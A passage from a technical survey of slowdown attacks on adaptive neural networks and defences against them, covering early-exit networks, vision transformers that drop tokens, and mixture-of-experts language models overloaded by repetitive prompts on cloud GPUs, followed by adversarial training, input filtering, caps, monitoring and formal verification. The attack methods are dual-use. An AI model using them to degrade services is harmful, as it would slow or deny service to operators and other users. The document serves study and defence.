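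This test also shows that the ceiling on added computation does not limit delay. Even if MSDNet saves 89% of its computation, an attack can multiply its computation by at most nine. But stopping an image from leaving at the first exit also adds a trip to the server, which may take much longer than running the extra layers. The attacker has to defeat only that exit, because any later exits are in the cloud. The attack also increases the server's load, sending it about 19 times as many images on CIFAR-10.

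Measurements on phones are rarer. In a summary of attacks on networks that skip layers or exit early, Rathnasuriya and colleagues mention a Samsung Galaxy S9+ that completed about 10,000 inferences normally but as few as 3,576 under attack. If both runs used the same amount of energy, an inference under attack used on average about 2.8 times as much energy as a normal one in the worst case.

### Overloading the devices that hold a few experts

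Changing a top-k router's decisions can slow a server down even though the number of operations stays the same. Large mixtures of experts often run on several graphics processors (GPUs), each holding some of the experts. In every layer, the GPUs have to wait for the one with the most work. *RepetitionCurse* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) exploits this with prompts that repeat one token thousands of times. The copies have almost identical representations inside the model, so the router sends nearly all of them to the same few experts. The GPUs holding those experts are overloaded while the others sit idle.

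The attacker only needs permission to send prompts, not access to weights or gradients or knowledge of the hardware. However, the prompts are obviously repetitive. The attack therefore shows how much harm concentrated routing can do, but not whether a small, hard-to-notice change to ordinary text could cause it.

Huang, Wang and colleagues calculate the greatest possible imbalance, which compares the busiest GPU's load with an equal share:

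maximum imbalance = min(k, E_d) / (k / M),

where k is the number of experts each token uses, M the number of GPUs and E_d the number of experts on each GPU. Mixtral-8x7B has eight experts per layer and uses two for each token. With one expert on each of eight GPUs, the maximum is 1 / (2/8) = 4. The two chosen experts then process every token, when each would normally process a quarter of them.

With two GPUs, the maximum slowdown is a factor of 2, and it occurs only if both chosen experts are on the same GPU. Otherwise, each GPU does half of the work and nothing slows down. A random pair of experts would share a GPU in 3 out of 7 cases. The attacker cannot choose which experts a repeated token activates, so the effect varies from layer to layer.

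The next table shows how much longer users waited for the first token on the researchers' own servers. A value of 1 means no added delay. Each batch contained 16,384 tokens, and hostile prompts replaced half or all of the ordinary ones.

| Model | GPUs | Half of the prompts hostile | All prompts hostile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral-8x7B | 2 | 1.07 | 1.23 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 4 | 1.31 | 1.75 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 8 | 1.61 | 2.48 |
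| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 8 | 1.12 | 1.22 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 32 | 1.53 | 2.15 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 8 | 1.07 | 1.22 |

The results for batches in which half the prompts are hostile matter most to other users, whose prompts wait for the same overloaded GPUs. If every prompt in a batch is hostile, the harm falls on other users' requests queued behind it. Spreading a model over more GPUs makes the attack stronger. On eight GPUs, the share of requests that missed the promised response time rose from 1% to between 1.4% and 13.6%, depending on the model.

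Huang, Wang and colleagues also tested commercial services, with 100 hostile and 100 ordinary prompts for each model. They left about a minute between requests to avoid disrupting the services. Mixtral-8x7B took an average of 25.8 seconds to begin answering a hostile prompt and 5.3 seconds for an ordinary one, a ratio of 4.9. The paper reports 3.06, which is the lower end of the ratio's 95% confidence interval. Across the eight services tested, these lower ends ranged from 1.5 to 4.7.

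Uneven routing probably does not explain the whole delay. For Mixtral-8x7B, the largest possible imbalance is a factor of 4, and it affects only the expert layers, so the total delay should rise by less than that. The measured ratio was 4.9, compared with at most 2.48 on the researchers' own servers. Queues, caching or other differences in how the provider handles the two kinds of prompt may have contributed. The test also timed only the attacker's own requests, so it does not show that other customers had to wait.

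### What an attack costs the attacker

Making a perturbation can take far more computation than the perturbation wastes. Hong and colleagues raise this objection themselves. The table shows the trade-off for VGG-16 on CIFAR-10, calculated from their settings and the common estimate that a backward pass takes twice as much computation as a forward pass. The unit is one full forward pass through the network.

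| DeepSloth perturbation | Computation to make it | Computation added per use | Uses needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| One for each image | 30 steps × 3 = 90 | 0.76 | about 120 |
| One for all images | 12 steps × 250 images × 3 = 9,000 | 0.15 | 60,000 |

As with GradMDM, a perturbation made for one image adds more work than it took to make only if the victim processes that image many times. The perturbation for all images takes more work to make and adds less each time, but it works on new images. A camera that takes 30 images a second would reach 60,000 in about 33 minutes, with no further computation by the attacker.

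A SlowFormer patch is also reusable and restores a much larger share of the saved computation, but it is visible. A trained generator such as DDAS lies between the two options because each new image needs one pass through the generator instead of 30 rounds of optimisation. RepetitionCurse needs no optimisation, though the attacker may have to pay the provider for very long prompts.

Whether the attacker and victim spend equal computation is also a poor measure of success, for instance when the victim runs on a small battery. In the edge-to-cloud test, the victim lost more time than the attacker spent, because the delay came from the network. However, the attacker's time of 2 milliseconds per image should be treated with some caution, because Hong and colleagues timed their attacks over a whole test set, and a graphics card can process many images in parallel. Someone altering a live video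 must finish 30 steps in sequence before each image reaches the model, and would probably need longer per image.

Whether extra computation causes a failure depends on the rest of the system. *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* lists several conditions, including how much spare time the system has and whether delays accumulate. For example, a camera might deliver an image every 33 milliseconds to a network that normally needs 20 milliseconds to process it. If an attack raises the processing time to 30 milliseconds, the network still keeps up. At 40 milliseconds, it falls about 7 milliseconds further behind with every image, and after one second the delay has grown to about 200 milliseconds. A system that drops late images avoids the growing delay but misses part of the scene.

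The survey also contrasts these attacks with ordinary denial-of-service attacks, which usually overwhelm a server with many requests. A slowdown input can be a single request of normal size, so limits on the number or size of requests may not stop it.

### How exposed current language models are

Blocking early exits can only remove the savings a model gets from them, and many recent language models could save very little by exiting early. *The Diminishing Returns of Early-Exit Decoding in Modern LLMs* (Wei, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested how many layers such models could skip while generating text. The exit rule had an unrealistic advantage because it could compare a layer's output with the final layer's output before deciding whether to stop. The researchers then looked for the threshold that skipped the most layers with an accuracy loss of no more than 5%.

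The table shows the share of layers skipped on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and on the GSM8K maths problems. The last column shows the most an attack could increase the number of layers run, calculated from the higher of the two shares.

| Model | Skipped on MMLU | Skipped on GSM8K | Largest possible rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 4.69% | 2.13% | 4.9% |
| Llama3-8B | 0.18% | 0.04% | 0.2% |
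| Llama4-Scout | 0.32% | 0.18% | 0.3% |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.10% | 0.62% | 0.6% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 7.26% | 4.48% | 7.8% |

Even for GPT-OSS-20B, blocking every early exit would add less than 8% to the computation. The multi-exit BERT classifiers attacked in 2023 were much more exposed because some of them normally ran fewer than half of their layers. Wei and colleagues attribute the decline to newer training methods and designs, which leave fewer redundant layers.

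These figures apply to models not trained for early exits. Extra training or additional classifiers can make early exits more useful, which would give an attacker more benefit to remove. Wei and colleagues found more potential for early exits in larger models, particularly dense ones with over 20 billion parameters. Each test used only 100 prompts, so the small differences between models are uncertain.

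Routers are a more likely target in current language models. Huang, Wang and colleagues examined 139 widely downloaded configurations of mixture-of-experts models and concluded that nearly all are vulnerable to attacks that concentrate tokens on a few experts. The danger depends on how a company runs the model. A model spread over 32 GPUs can lose much of its speed because the GPUs wait for one another, which doesn't happen on a single GPU.

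### Attacks on deployed systems

As of October 2026, there appears to be no public report of a real attacker slowing a deployed system by changing its gates, exits or routing decisions. The RepetitionCurse tests on commercial services come closest, but researchers deliberately ran them at a low rate. Rathnasuriya and colleagues cite a 6,000-fold slowdown of Microsoft's Azure translation service caused by sponge examples. They class it with attacks that make a model take more steps to produce its output, not with attacks on skipped layers or early exits.

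They also note that most experiments in this field use small or synthetic datasets and that demonstrations on large production systems are lacking. The absence of known incidents is only weak evidence that deployed systems are safe. If an attack leaves the answers correct, an operator may mistake the delay for heavy traffic, and a company that notices an attack may not disclose it.

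## Defences tested by experiment

The defences researchers have tested make attacks on adaptive networks less harmful, but each reduces the network's accuracy, speed or ability to adapt. Tests can also overstate how well a defence works if the attack targets the wrong exit or does not account for the defence.

### Training on perturbed images

Hong and colleagues tested whether adversarial training, the standard defence against wrong answers, also prevents slowdowns. They trained VGG-16 on CIFAR-10 images perturbed with ten steps of PGD, added early exits, and then trained the exits on several kinds of perturbed images. The table shows the efficacy of each version, with accuracy in brackets. The first row is a network with no adversarial training.

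| Perturbed images used to train the exits | Clean images | Averaged PGD | DeepSloth |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.77 (89%) | 0.85 (10%) | 0.01 (13%) |
| Standard PGD | 0.61 (72%) | 0.64 (23%) | 0.33 (70%) |
| Averaged PGD | 0.53 (72%) | 0.47 (35%) | 0.32 (70%) |
| DeepSloth | 0.74 (72%) | 0.82 (14%) | 0.44 (67%) |
| DeepSloth and standard PGD | 0.61 (73%) | 0.63 (23%) | 0.33 (70%) |

Training protected the networks' accuracy better than their speed. Under DeepSloth, the trained networks kept an accuracy of 67% to 70%, close to their level on clean images, but lost about 40% or more of their efficacy. Training also lowered their accuracy on clean images by 16 or 17 percentage points.

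Most versions also did more work on clean images. Since efficacy is roughly the share of computation saved, the untrained network uses about 23% of its full computation on a clean image and 99% under attack. With exits trained on standard PGD, the figures are 39% and 67%. If an attacker perturbs a share p of all images, the two networks use the same average amount when

0.23 + 0.76p = 0.39 + 0.28p,

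which gives p = 1/3. This training therefore saves computation only if more than a third of the images are hostile. Training the exits on DeepSloth images alone pays off much sooner, at about 6.5%, because it leaves clean efficacy almost unchanged. But under averaged PGD, that network scored only 14%, compared with 35% for the one trained on averaged PGD. Under standard PGD it still scored 38%, about as much as the others, probably because its shared layers had also been trained on PGD images.

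### Why the two aims conflict

A simple model of one exit with two classes shows why protection from slowdowns can weaken protection from errors. Let z be the logarithm of the correct class's probability divided by the wrong class's. A confidence threshold q then corresponds to a limit of

T = log( q / (1 − q) ).

The network stops with the correct answer if z is at least T, stops with the wrong answer if z is at most −T, and otherwise continues. An attacker has to lower z by slightly more than z − T to cause a slowdown, and by z + T to make the exit return the wrong answer.

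If z is 3, the confidence is 95%. With a threshold of 0.8, an attacker must shift z by 1.61 to cause a slowdown and by 4.39 to cause a wrong answer. Lowering the threshold to 0.6 changes these distances to 2.59 and 3.41. The two distances always add up to 2z, so changing the threshold makes one attack harder and the other easier. Training can make both attacks harder by raising z or by reducing how far a perturbation moves it.

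PGD training seems to reduce the movement but also to make the exits less confident on clean images, so more images continue past them. DeepSloth training may make the exits too confident, because it pairs images that have unclear features with definite labels and so rewards confidence on weak evidence. The DeepSloth-trained network's efficacy of 0.82 under averaged PGD fits this explanation, since its exits still stopped images early, mostly with wrong answers. Hong and colleagues described the trade-off but did not test its cause.

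The results were worse for language classifiers. *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* reports that adversarial training failed in the WAFFLE experiments, while cleaning the input first, for example with a conversational model, worked comparatively well. However, a conversational model usually needs far more computation than the BERT classifier it would protect, so cleaning every text this way could use more computation than early exits save.

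### Training every exit to resist wrong answers

Other defences try to keep a multi-exit network's answers correct. Networks trained to resist attacks tend to be less accurate on clean images. A larger network can reduce this loss but takes more computation. In *Triple Wins*, Hu, Chen and colleagues (2020) added early exits to save some of that computation, and claimed to improve accuracy, robustness and efficiency together.

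Their training adds up the errors of all exits on both the clean image x and the perturbed image x + v:

Σ [ loss(Fᵢ(x), y) + loss(Fᵢ(x + v), y) ],

where Fᵢ is the output of exit i and y the correct label. They made the perturbations in three ways. A single attack raises the error of one exit, and an average attack raises the average error of all exits. A max-average attack makes one perturbation for each exit and keeps the one that causes the highest average error across the network.

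None of these attacks is designed to keep the exits unsure. Hong and colleagues ran the closest test of such training against a slowdown, using a method adapted from *Triple Wins*. The efficacy of exits trained on averaged PGD still fell from 0.53 to 0.32 under DeepSloth. A network can therefore give robust answers and compute efficiently on ordinary images, but still lose much of that efficiency to an attacker.

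Training all exits together leaves another weakness. Because the exits share layers, a perturbation made for one often fools others. *NEO-KD* (Ham, Park and colleagues, 2023) measured this in an MSDNet with seven exits, trained on CIFAR-100 with the *Triple Wins* method. A perturbation aimed at one exit fooled each of the others 23.7% of the time on average.

NEO-KD uses knowledge distillation, in which one classifier learns to imitate another's output. In the usual version for multi-exit networks, all exits imitate the last one. This made the exits more alike and raised the rate to 33.4%. NEO-KD instead gives each exit two targets for a perturbed image. The first is the average output of that exit and its immediate neighbours on the clean image. The second keeps the correct class but divides the wrong classes among the exits, so that no two learn to favour the same mistake.

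Suppose a network has three exits and four classes, and every exit gives the clean image probabilities of 0.6, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1, with the first class correct. The second target keeps one wrong class per exit and rescales the rest to add up to 1:

| Exit | Class 1 (correct) | Class 2 | Class 3 | Class 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.86 | 0 | 0.14 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.86 | 0 | 0 | 0.14 |

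The classes change hands at random in every round of training, so no exit becomes permanently biased towards one of them.

NEO-KD lowered the success rate of perturbations against other exits to 20.1%. Under the average attack, it raised accuracy, averaged over all exits, from 40.0% to 44.2% on CIFAR-10 and from 25.6% to 30.0% on ImageNet. Accuracy on clean images hardly changed. The gain under attack required both distillation targets. Used alone on CIFAR-10, the neighbours' average gave 41.0% and the divided classes gave 39.0%, slightly less than training without distillation.

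Ham and colleagues also report that NEO-KD needed 48% less computation to reach 41.2% accuracy under the average attack on CIFAR-10. These attacks aimed to cause wrong answers, so the result does not show how the network would respond to an attack on its stopping rule.

NEO-KD's tests with other attacks are less convincing. On CIFAR-100, it scored 39.4% under AutoAttack, usually one of the strongest attacks, but only 22.8% under 100 steps of PGD. The tests used a modified AutoAttack that counted an image as a success only if it fooled every exit, which probably made it a weak test of each exit separately. The paper also lists identical figures for AutoAttack and another attack, so one set may be a copying error.

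### Attacking the exits that give the answer

A fixed attack can overestimate robustness if the network answers from an exit that the attack did not target. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Adversarial Robustness of Multi-Exit Neural Networks in an Attack-Defense Game*, call this attack-defence mismatch. They built an 18-layer residual network with four exits that always answers from the third, and their supplement compares attacks on each exit. These are the results on CIFAR-10 with 20 steps of PGD:

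| Exit attacked | Accuracy of the third exit |
|---|---|
| First | 75.4% |
| Second | 65.8% |
| Third | 45.9% |
| Fourth | 56.5% |
| All four, averaged | 52.1% |

Attacking only the final classifier would overestimate this network's accuracy under attack by more than ten percentage points. Attacking all the exits does not solve the problem, because part of the attack then goes toward exits that do not affect the answer.

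The evaluation scheme of Xu and colleagues, AIMER, adapts the attack to the way the network uses its exits. It first estimates how often the network answers from each exit or combination of exits. For a network with a confidence rule, it counts the exits that images take under an average attack. It then tests every attack target against every way of answering, on a sample of 640 images, and records the accuracies in a table M. Finally, it chooses the target a with the lowest expected accuracy,

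Σ s(d) · M(a, d),

where s(d) is the probability that the network answers from d. The attack algorithm itself stays the same.

The next table compares AIMER with whichever of the three older attack forms caused the most errors. Both columns show accuracy before and after the switch to AIMER.

| Network | 100 steps of PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| Always answers from the third exit, CIFAR-10 | 49.7% to 43.2% | 55.9% to 42.4% |
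| VGG-16 with the *Triple Wins* method, SVHN | 36.0% to 35.7% | 39.5% to 38.6% |
| MSDNet with fast adversarial training, CIFAR-10 | 38.4% to 33.7% | 34.2% to 33.6% |

Xu and colleagues emphasise the largest gap, 13.5 percentage points, but it comes from a network they built to demonstrate the problem. The gap was about one point or less in every attack they tried on the *Triple Wins* method, and it reached 4.7 points for fast adversarial training, a method from 2022. They criticise the evaluation of NEO-KD on the same grounds but did not retest it, so the size of any overestimate is unknown.

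AIMER can miss attacks on networks with confidence rules because it treats the choice of exit as random. An attacker can influence that choice, for example by lowering an early exit's confidence so that the image continues to an exit that gives a wrong answer. Xu and colleagues list this simplification as a limitation.

### Choosing exits at random

A defender can also make the network pick its exit at random, so that the attacker has to create the perturbation without knowing which exit will answer. NEED, proposed by Xu and colleagues, models this as a game in which the defender tries to maximise accuracy and the attacker tries to minimise it. It finds the probabilities of choosing each exit that give the highest accuracy against an attacker who knows those probabilities.

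A game with two exits shows how this works. The accuracies in the table are invented.

| | Network answers from exit 1 | Network answers from exit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker targets exit 1 | 40% | 60% |
| Attacker targets exit 2 | 65% | 45% |

If the network always uses exit 1, the attacker targets it and accuracy is 40%. Always using exit 2 gives 45%. Now suppose the network uses exit 1 with probability p. Its expected accuracy is

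60 − 20p if the attacker targets exit 1
45 + 20p if the attacker targets exit 2.

The attacker will choose the lower value, so the defender should make the two equal. This happens at p = 0.375, where accuracy is 52.5% whichever exit the attacker targets. If the attacker targets each exit half of the time, accuracy is also 52.5% whatever the network does. Neither side can therefore improve by changing its strategy alone, which makes this a Nash equilibrium. Random choice raises accuracy by 7.5 percentage points in this example without changing the classifiers.

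Real gains were smaller. The table shows accuracy under AIMER with 20 steps of PGD.

| Network and data | No early exits | Fixed exit | Confidence rule | NEED |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18-layer residual network, CIFAR-10 | 49.8% | 50.7% | 51.3% | 52.8% |
| VGG-16, SVHN | 43.4% | 42.3% | 42.3% | 45.3% |

These networks had adversarial training. For a VGG-16 without it, NEED raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 0.1% to only 1.7% under the same kind of attack. Choosing exits at random cannot help much if a perturbation fools all of them.

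NEED would also stop slowdown attacks, although Xu and colleagues measured accuracy, not computation. The random choice does not depend on the image, so no perturbation can change how much of the network runs. But the network can no longer save computation by recognising easy images. If exit 1 in the example uses 40% of the full computation, the average is

0.375 × 40% + 0.625 × 100% = 77.5%,

for easy and hard images alike.

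The protection also weakens if an attacker can try repeatedly. If a perturbed image fools exit 1 but not exit 2, one attempt has a 37.5% chance of success, but the chance that at least one of five attempts succeeds is 90% (1 − 0.625⁵). An attacker with more computation can also average the gradient over many random choices of exit. In the supplement's comparison, on a network with a confidence rule, averaging over 20 draws reduced accuracy to 45.1%, about the same as AIMER's 45.2%, but took 20 times as long per image.

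Both methods become impractical with many exits because they consider every combination of exits. A network with L exits has 2ᴸ − 1 combinations, which is 15 for four exits and 16,383 for the 14 exits in Hong and colleagues' VGG-16. The full table for that network would have about 268 million entries.

### Filtering images before a vision transformer

A defender can try to remove the perturbation instead of changing the network. *MOAT* (Goyal, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2026) does this for vision transformers that drop tokens. It first resizes the image by a random factor between 0.9 and 1.1 and crops or pads it to its original size, which shifts the perturbation relative to the patches. A median filter then replaces each pixel with the middle value in its three-by-three neighbourhood, removing isolated changes. Finally, JPEG compression at quality 75 discards some of the remaining fine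 detail.

Goyal and colleagues tested MOAT on transformers that used Adaptive Token Sampling. They attacked 500 ImageNet images with DeSparsify, which computes a separate perturbation for each image. Each cell shows billions of operations per image, with accuracy in brackets.

| Input | Small model | Tiny model |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 3.12 (83.5%) | 0.83 (79.0%) |
| Attacked | 3.98 (65.1%) | 1.05 (55.4%) |
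| Attacked, with MOAT | 3.26 (73.7%) | 0.87 (64.8%) |
| Clean, with MOAT | 3.16 (76.5%) | 0.83 (67.4%) |

MOAT removed most of the added computation in both models and used only 0.007 billion operations. A diffusion model that cleans the image would use 594 billion, about 131 times as many as the small transformer. But MOAT lowered accuracy on clean images by 7 percentage points in the small model and almost 12 in the tiny one.

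Goyal and colleagues state that MOAT keeps computation within 3.4% of the level without an attack. This figure matches the 3.4-percentage-point drop in the tiny model's savings, from 34.8% to 31.4% of its full computation. The number of operations rose by between 4% and 5% relative to the count without an attack.

Milder filtering preserves more accuracy but weakens the defence. In the small model, narrowing the resize range and raising the JPEG quality to 90 brought clean accuracy to 79.1%, while the reported share of saved computation that the attack restored rose from 7.5% to 12.1%. Much stronger filtering reduced this share to 2.3% but left clean accuracy at 51.4%.

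The attacker in these tests knew the transformer but did not take MOAT into account when making the perturbations. Goyal and colleagues discuss an attacker who knows the filters but did not test one. They argue that random resizing makes gradients unstable and that the rounding in JPEG compression blocks them. Attackers can use known methods to overcome both problems. They can average the gradient over many random sizes, and they can replace the rounding with a smooth approximation when computing the gradient, as Tao and colleagues did for hard gates. Such attacks need more computation, but the MOAT experiment does not show how much protection would remain against them.

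*GateDrain* (2026), a paper on attacks that overload cloud servers, mentions a related defence called DefQ, which applies quantization (rounding numbers more coarsely) before a multi-exit model. DefQ's creators conjecture that defences of this kind survive adaptive attacks. The poor record of defences that relied on unreliable gradients, including k-winners-take-all, is a reason to test that conjecture before trusting it.

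### Limiting computation

A cap limits the damage without identifying hostile inputs. In the earlier example of a network with exits at 25%, 60% and 100% of its full cost, an attack can raise average computation from 50.5% to 100%. If the operator makes every image leave by the second exit, normal computation falls to

0.5 × 25% + 0.5 × 60% = 42.5%,

and no attack can raise it above 60%. In exchange, the fifth of images that would have run to the end have to accept the second exit's answer, even when nobody is attacking. An attacker can still use all the computation up to the cap.

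For vision transformers, DeSparsify proposed an upper limit on the number of tokens. Goyal and colleagues point out that a fixed limit makes the network less adaptive and may remove useful tokens from complicated images. A crowded street scene, for example, could need most of its tokens, while a picture of a single bird might stay under the limit. A cap on operations also doesn't prevent attacks from changing a top-k router's choices, so researchers have turned to router training and bounded scores.

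The operator can instead limit the total work that a group of inputs may use. *GateDrain* limits how much cloud work a system accepts after a device's confidence test, and does not try to detect or remove the perturbation. Such a limit protects the server from overload, but perturbed inputs can still take capacity from clean ones. Suppose 50 clean and 50 perturbed CIFAR-10 images arrive at the split MSDNet that Hong and colleagues attacked. About 5% of the clean images and 96% of the perturbed ones trigger a request to the cloud, which makes 2.5 clean and 48 perturbed requests on average. If the server accepts ten requests at random, each clean request has about a one-in-five chance of being accepted. Separate limits for each user would prevent this, unless the attacker has many accounts.

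### Flagging users who rarely exit early

Because adversarial training gave only partial protection, Hong and colleagues suggested flagging users whose inputs fail to exit early more often than clean inputs do. They did not test the idea, but their figures for the split MSDNet allow a rough calculation.

Suppose each user sends 100 images, and the operator flags anyone whose number of cloud requests is more than three standard deviations above the average for normal users. On CIFAR-10, a normal user makes about 5 requests, with a standard deviation of 2.2, so the limit is about 11.5. On Tiny ImageNet, where 67% of clean images go to the cloud, the standard deviation is 4.7 and the limit is about 81.

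An attacker who perturbs every image would exceed either limit, but one who mixes in clean images could perturb about 7% of images on CIFAR-10, or 43% on Tiny ImageNet, before the expected number of requests reached the limit. Monitoring therefore works best for networks whose images nearly always exit early, and these networks also have the most savings to lose.

This calculation assumes that honest users send images like those in the test set. A security camera may produce unclear images for hours at night, so the network's operator could mistake the camera's owner for an attacker. Flagging also requires a history of inputs, so it cannot stop a single slow image or an attacker who opens a new account for every few requests.

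## Proving that a perturbation cannot change the outcome

A failed attack shows only that one search found no harmful perturbation. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a tutorial on certifiable networks, notes that stronger attacks later broke many defences that lacked guarantees. Verification instead proves a statement about every input within the perturbation budget. *Robust and Accurate* (Horváth, Müller and colleagues, 2022) explains that attacks give an upper bound on a network's robustness and proofs give a lower bound. If attacks fool a network on 40 of 100 images and a verifier proves 35 others safe, then between 35 and 60 of the images are safe.

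### Bounding each layer

If each pixel value may change by at most ε, the allowed inputs form a box with one dimension per pixel value. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) describes verification as checking whether this box contains any input that leads to a wrong decision. A verifier uses the box to compute a range for every value in the first layer, uses those ranges to compute ranges for the second layer, and continues to the output. If the final ranges exclude every wrong decision, no input in the box can cause one.

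For example, take a network with a single input x, a clean value of 0.5 and a budget of 0.1, so that x lies between 0.4 and 0.6. The first layer computes

a = max(0, x − 0.5)
b = max(0, 0.5 − x),

and the output is a + b. Both a and b lie between 0 and 0.1, so adding their ranges gives an output between 0 and 0.2. If a wrong decision requires an output above 0.15, this result settles nothing. The true maximum is 0.1, because a and b are never positive together, but the separate ranges do not record that.

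Verifiers have two main remedies. Branch and bound splits the box into smaller ones. Below 0.5, a is zero and b is at most 0.1, and above 0.5 the roles are reversed, so the output never exceeds 0.1. The number of boxes can double with each round of splitting, which makes large networks slow to verify. Linear bound propagation instead uses formulas that depend on the input:

a ≤ 0.05 + (x − 0.5)/2
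b ≤ 0.05 − (x − 0.5)/2.

When the verifier adds these bounds, the terms with x cancel and leave 0.1. The program α,β-CROWN combines both methods. It came first among seven tools in a 2025 competition described in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025). The organisers gave 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample and deducted 150 for a wrong result. They gave no points for an inconclusive result, which is not evidence for or against robustness.

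### Bounds around an exit threshold

Suppose an early exit stops the computation when its confidence is at least 0.90. If the verifier bounds the confidence between 0.92 and 0.99, every allowed image stops at this exit, and only the exit's label needs checking. This check is easy if no hard gates come before the exit, because the probabilities then change continuously across the box of allowed images. A change of label would require a point where two classes tie, and confidence there would be at most 0.5, which is below the verified minimum of 0.92.

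If the bounds are 0.85 and 0.97, some images may stop at the exit and others may continue, so the verifier has to check the exit's label for those that stop and the later layers for those that continue. The bounds may also be too loose. If the true minimum is 0.91, splitting the box could show that every image stops.

A proof that the label stays the same has to cover every path that an allowed input can take, so each undecided gate or exit adds cases to check.

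### A robustness property for early exits

Elboher, Raviv and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Efficiency and Safety*, defined robustness for networks with early exits and showed how to check it with existing verifiers. Let w be the network's label for the clean image, T the exit threshold and pₖ(i) the probability that exit k gives to class i. A counterexample is an allowed image for which some exit k and some wrong class i satisfy

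pₖ(i) > T, and pₑ(w) < T at every earlier exit e.

At the final classifier, the first condition becomes that class i scores higher than w. The second condition ensures that the image has not already exited with the original label. It may have exited earlier with another wrong label, but that would also be a counterexample. The network is robust around the clean image if no counterexample exists.

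The baseline algorithm takes the exits in order. For each exit, it gives the verifier only the part of the network up to that point and checks every wrong class. With E early exits and C classes, this takes up to

E · (C − 1) + 1

queries, or 19 for two exits and ten classes. The method fails in tools that do not properly support the softmax function. Elboher and colleagues used α,β-CROWN.

Their faster algorithm adds two checks at each exit:

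- If the probability of w cannot fall below T, every image that reaches this exit leaves with the original label. The algorithm declares the network safe and ignores the later layers.
- If the probability of w cannot fall below 1 − T, no other class can exceed T, because the probabilities add up to 1. No image can leave here with a wrong label, so the algorithm goes straight to the next exit.

Suppose T is 0.90 and the probability of "cat", the original label, lies between 0.85 and 0.97 at the first exit. The first check fails, but the second succeeds because no other class can exceed 0.15. At the second exit, the probability of "cat" lies between 0.93 and 0.99, so the algorithm stops there. It has proved that every allowed image gets the label "cat", although some may leave at the first exit and others at the second.

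If the verifier is sound and complete, so are both algorithms: they never give a wrong result and, with unlimited time, always finish. In the worst case, the time grows exponentially with the number of neurons. If all allowed images leave at the same exit, which Elboher and colleagues call trace stability, only the neurons up to that exit count toward this growth. A network with ten ReLUs in each of six layers has 2⁶⁰ combinations of active and inactive units, but only 2²⁰, about a million, in its first two layers. Trace stability makes proofs faster, but the algorithms do not require it.

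### Networks and budgets tested

Elboher and colleagues used 100 images per benchmark, five perturbation budgets from 0.001 to 0.1 and a limit of 30 minutes per image. The table shows the average time to prove an image safe and the number of queries left unresolved.

| Network and data | Parameters | Time, baseline | Time, faster algorithm | Unresolved, baseline | Unresolved, faster algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
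| Six-layer network, MNIST (handwritten digits) | 1.5 million | 13 s | 1.1 s | 672 | 652 |
| LeNet-5, CIFAR-10 | 0.6 million | 57 s | 7.3 s | 253 | 256 |
| 18-layer residual network, CIFAR-10 | 11.2 million | 409 s | 43 s | 159 | 162 |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 33.8 million | no proofs | 1,532 s | 68 | 53 |

The extra checks made proofs about 8 to 11 times as fast in the first three networks and made proofs possible in VGG-16. They slightly slowed the search for counterexamples, which usually took seconds. The unresolved counts are hard to turn into percentages, because 100 images at five budgets would give only 500 queries, and the MNIST count is higher than that.

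Adding exits also made networks easier to verify. For the residual network on CIFAR-10, the total time for proofs of safety fell from 93 to 22 minutes on an Apple M3 computer, and from 79 to 17 minutes on an Nvidia A100 graphics card. In a harder test on CIFAR-100, with 25 images at each of three budgets, the verifier resolved 59 of the 75 queries with exits and 46 without. The difference came mainly from 14 proofs of safety at a budget of 0.001, for which the verifier took about an hour with exits but reached its two-hour limit without them.

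These proofs apply only to the network with exits. If every allowed image leaves at the first exit, the proof does not cover the final classifier, which might still be easy to fool. Elboher and colleagues found that the version without exits was the most robust, although it took the longest to verify.

They measured robustness as the share of resolved queries that were safe, so a network can appear more robust just because it is easier to verify. In one test, they moved the only exit of a residual network from the second block to the first. Safe results rose from 85 to 121, and they concluded that the earlier exit made the network more robust. But counterexamples barely rose, from 108 to 109, while unresolved queries fell from 227 to 190, so the earlier exit may only have made existing robustness easier to prove. The result therefore weakly supports Haque and Yang's similar conclusion about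 early exits.

The budgets are also small. A budget of 0.001 is about a quarter of one brightness step, so changing any pixel in an ordinary image file by even one step exceeds it. The 14 CIFAR-100 proofs therefore matter only if an attacker can supply finer values directly to the network. At 0.01, still a third of DeepSloth's budget, the verifier proved none of the CIFAR-100 images safe.

### Same label, same path and bounded cost

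A proof about an adaptive network can guarantee three different things:

| Guarantee | What stays fixed for every allowed input | What an attacker may still do |
|---|---|---|
| Same label | The network's answer | Increase computation or change the path |
| Same path | Every gate, exit and routing decision | Change the answer within that path |
| Bounded cost | A maximum amount of computation | Change the answer, or the path within the limit |

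The property defined by Elboher and colleagues guarantees only that the label stays the same, so a slowdown that preserves the answer, such as the DeepSloth variant with 81% accuracy, does not violate it. To prove that the path also stays the same, one must show that no gate or exit decision can flip, which means that the perturbation budget is smaller than every flip distance along the path. For skipped layers and early exits, the same path also means the same amount of computation.

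Their faster algorithm can nevertheless prove more than the property requires. If its first check succeeds at an exit, the network stops at or before that exit for every allowed image, which limits computation. In the earlier example, no perturbation within the budget can force the network past the second exit. If the check succeeds at the first exit, all allowed images also take the same path.

In the residual network on CIFAR-10, 39 of the images that the verifier proved safe normally left at the first exit, and the proofs for 37 of them ended there. Elboher and colleagues present this result as evidence for trace stability, but it also rules out slowdown attacks on those 37 images within the tested perturbation budget.

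They tested only exits with a confidence threshold and left other exit rules and forms of adaptive computation to future work.

### Including the choice of network in the proof

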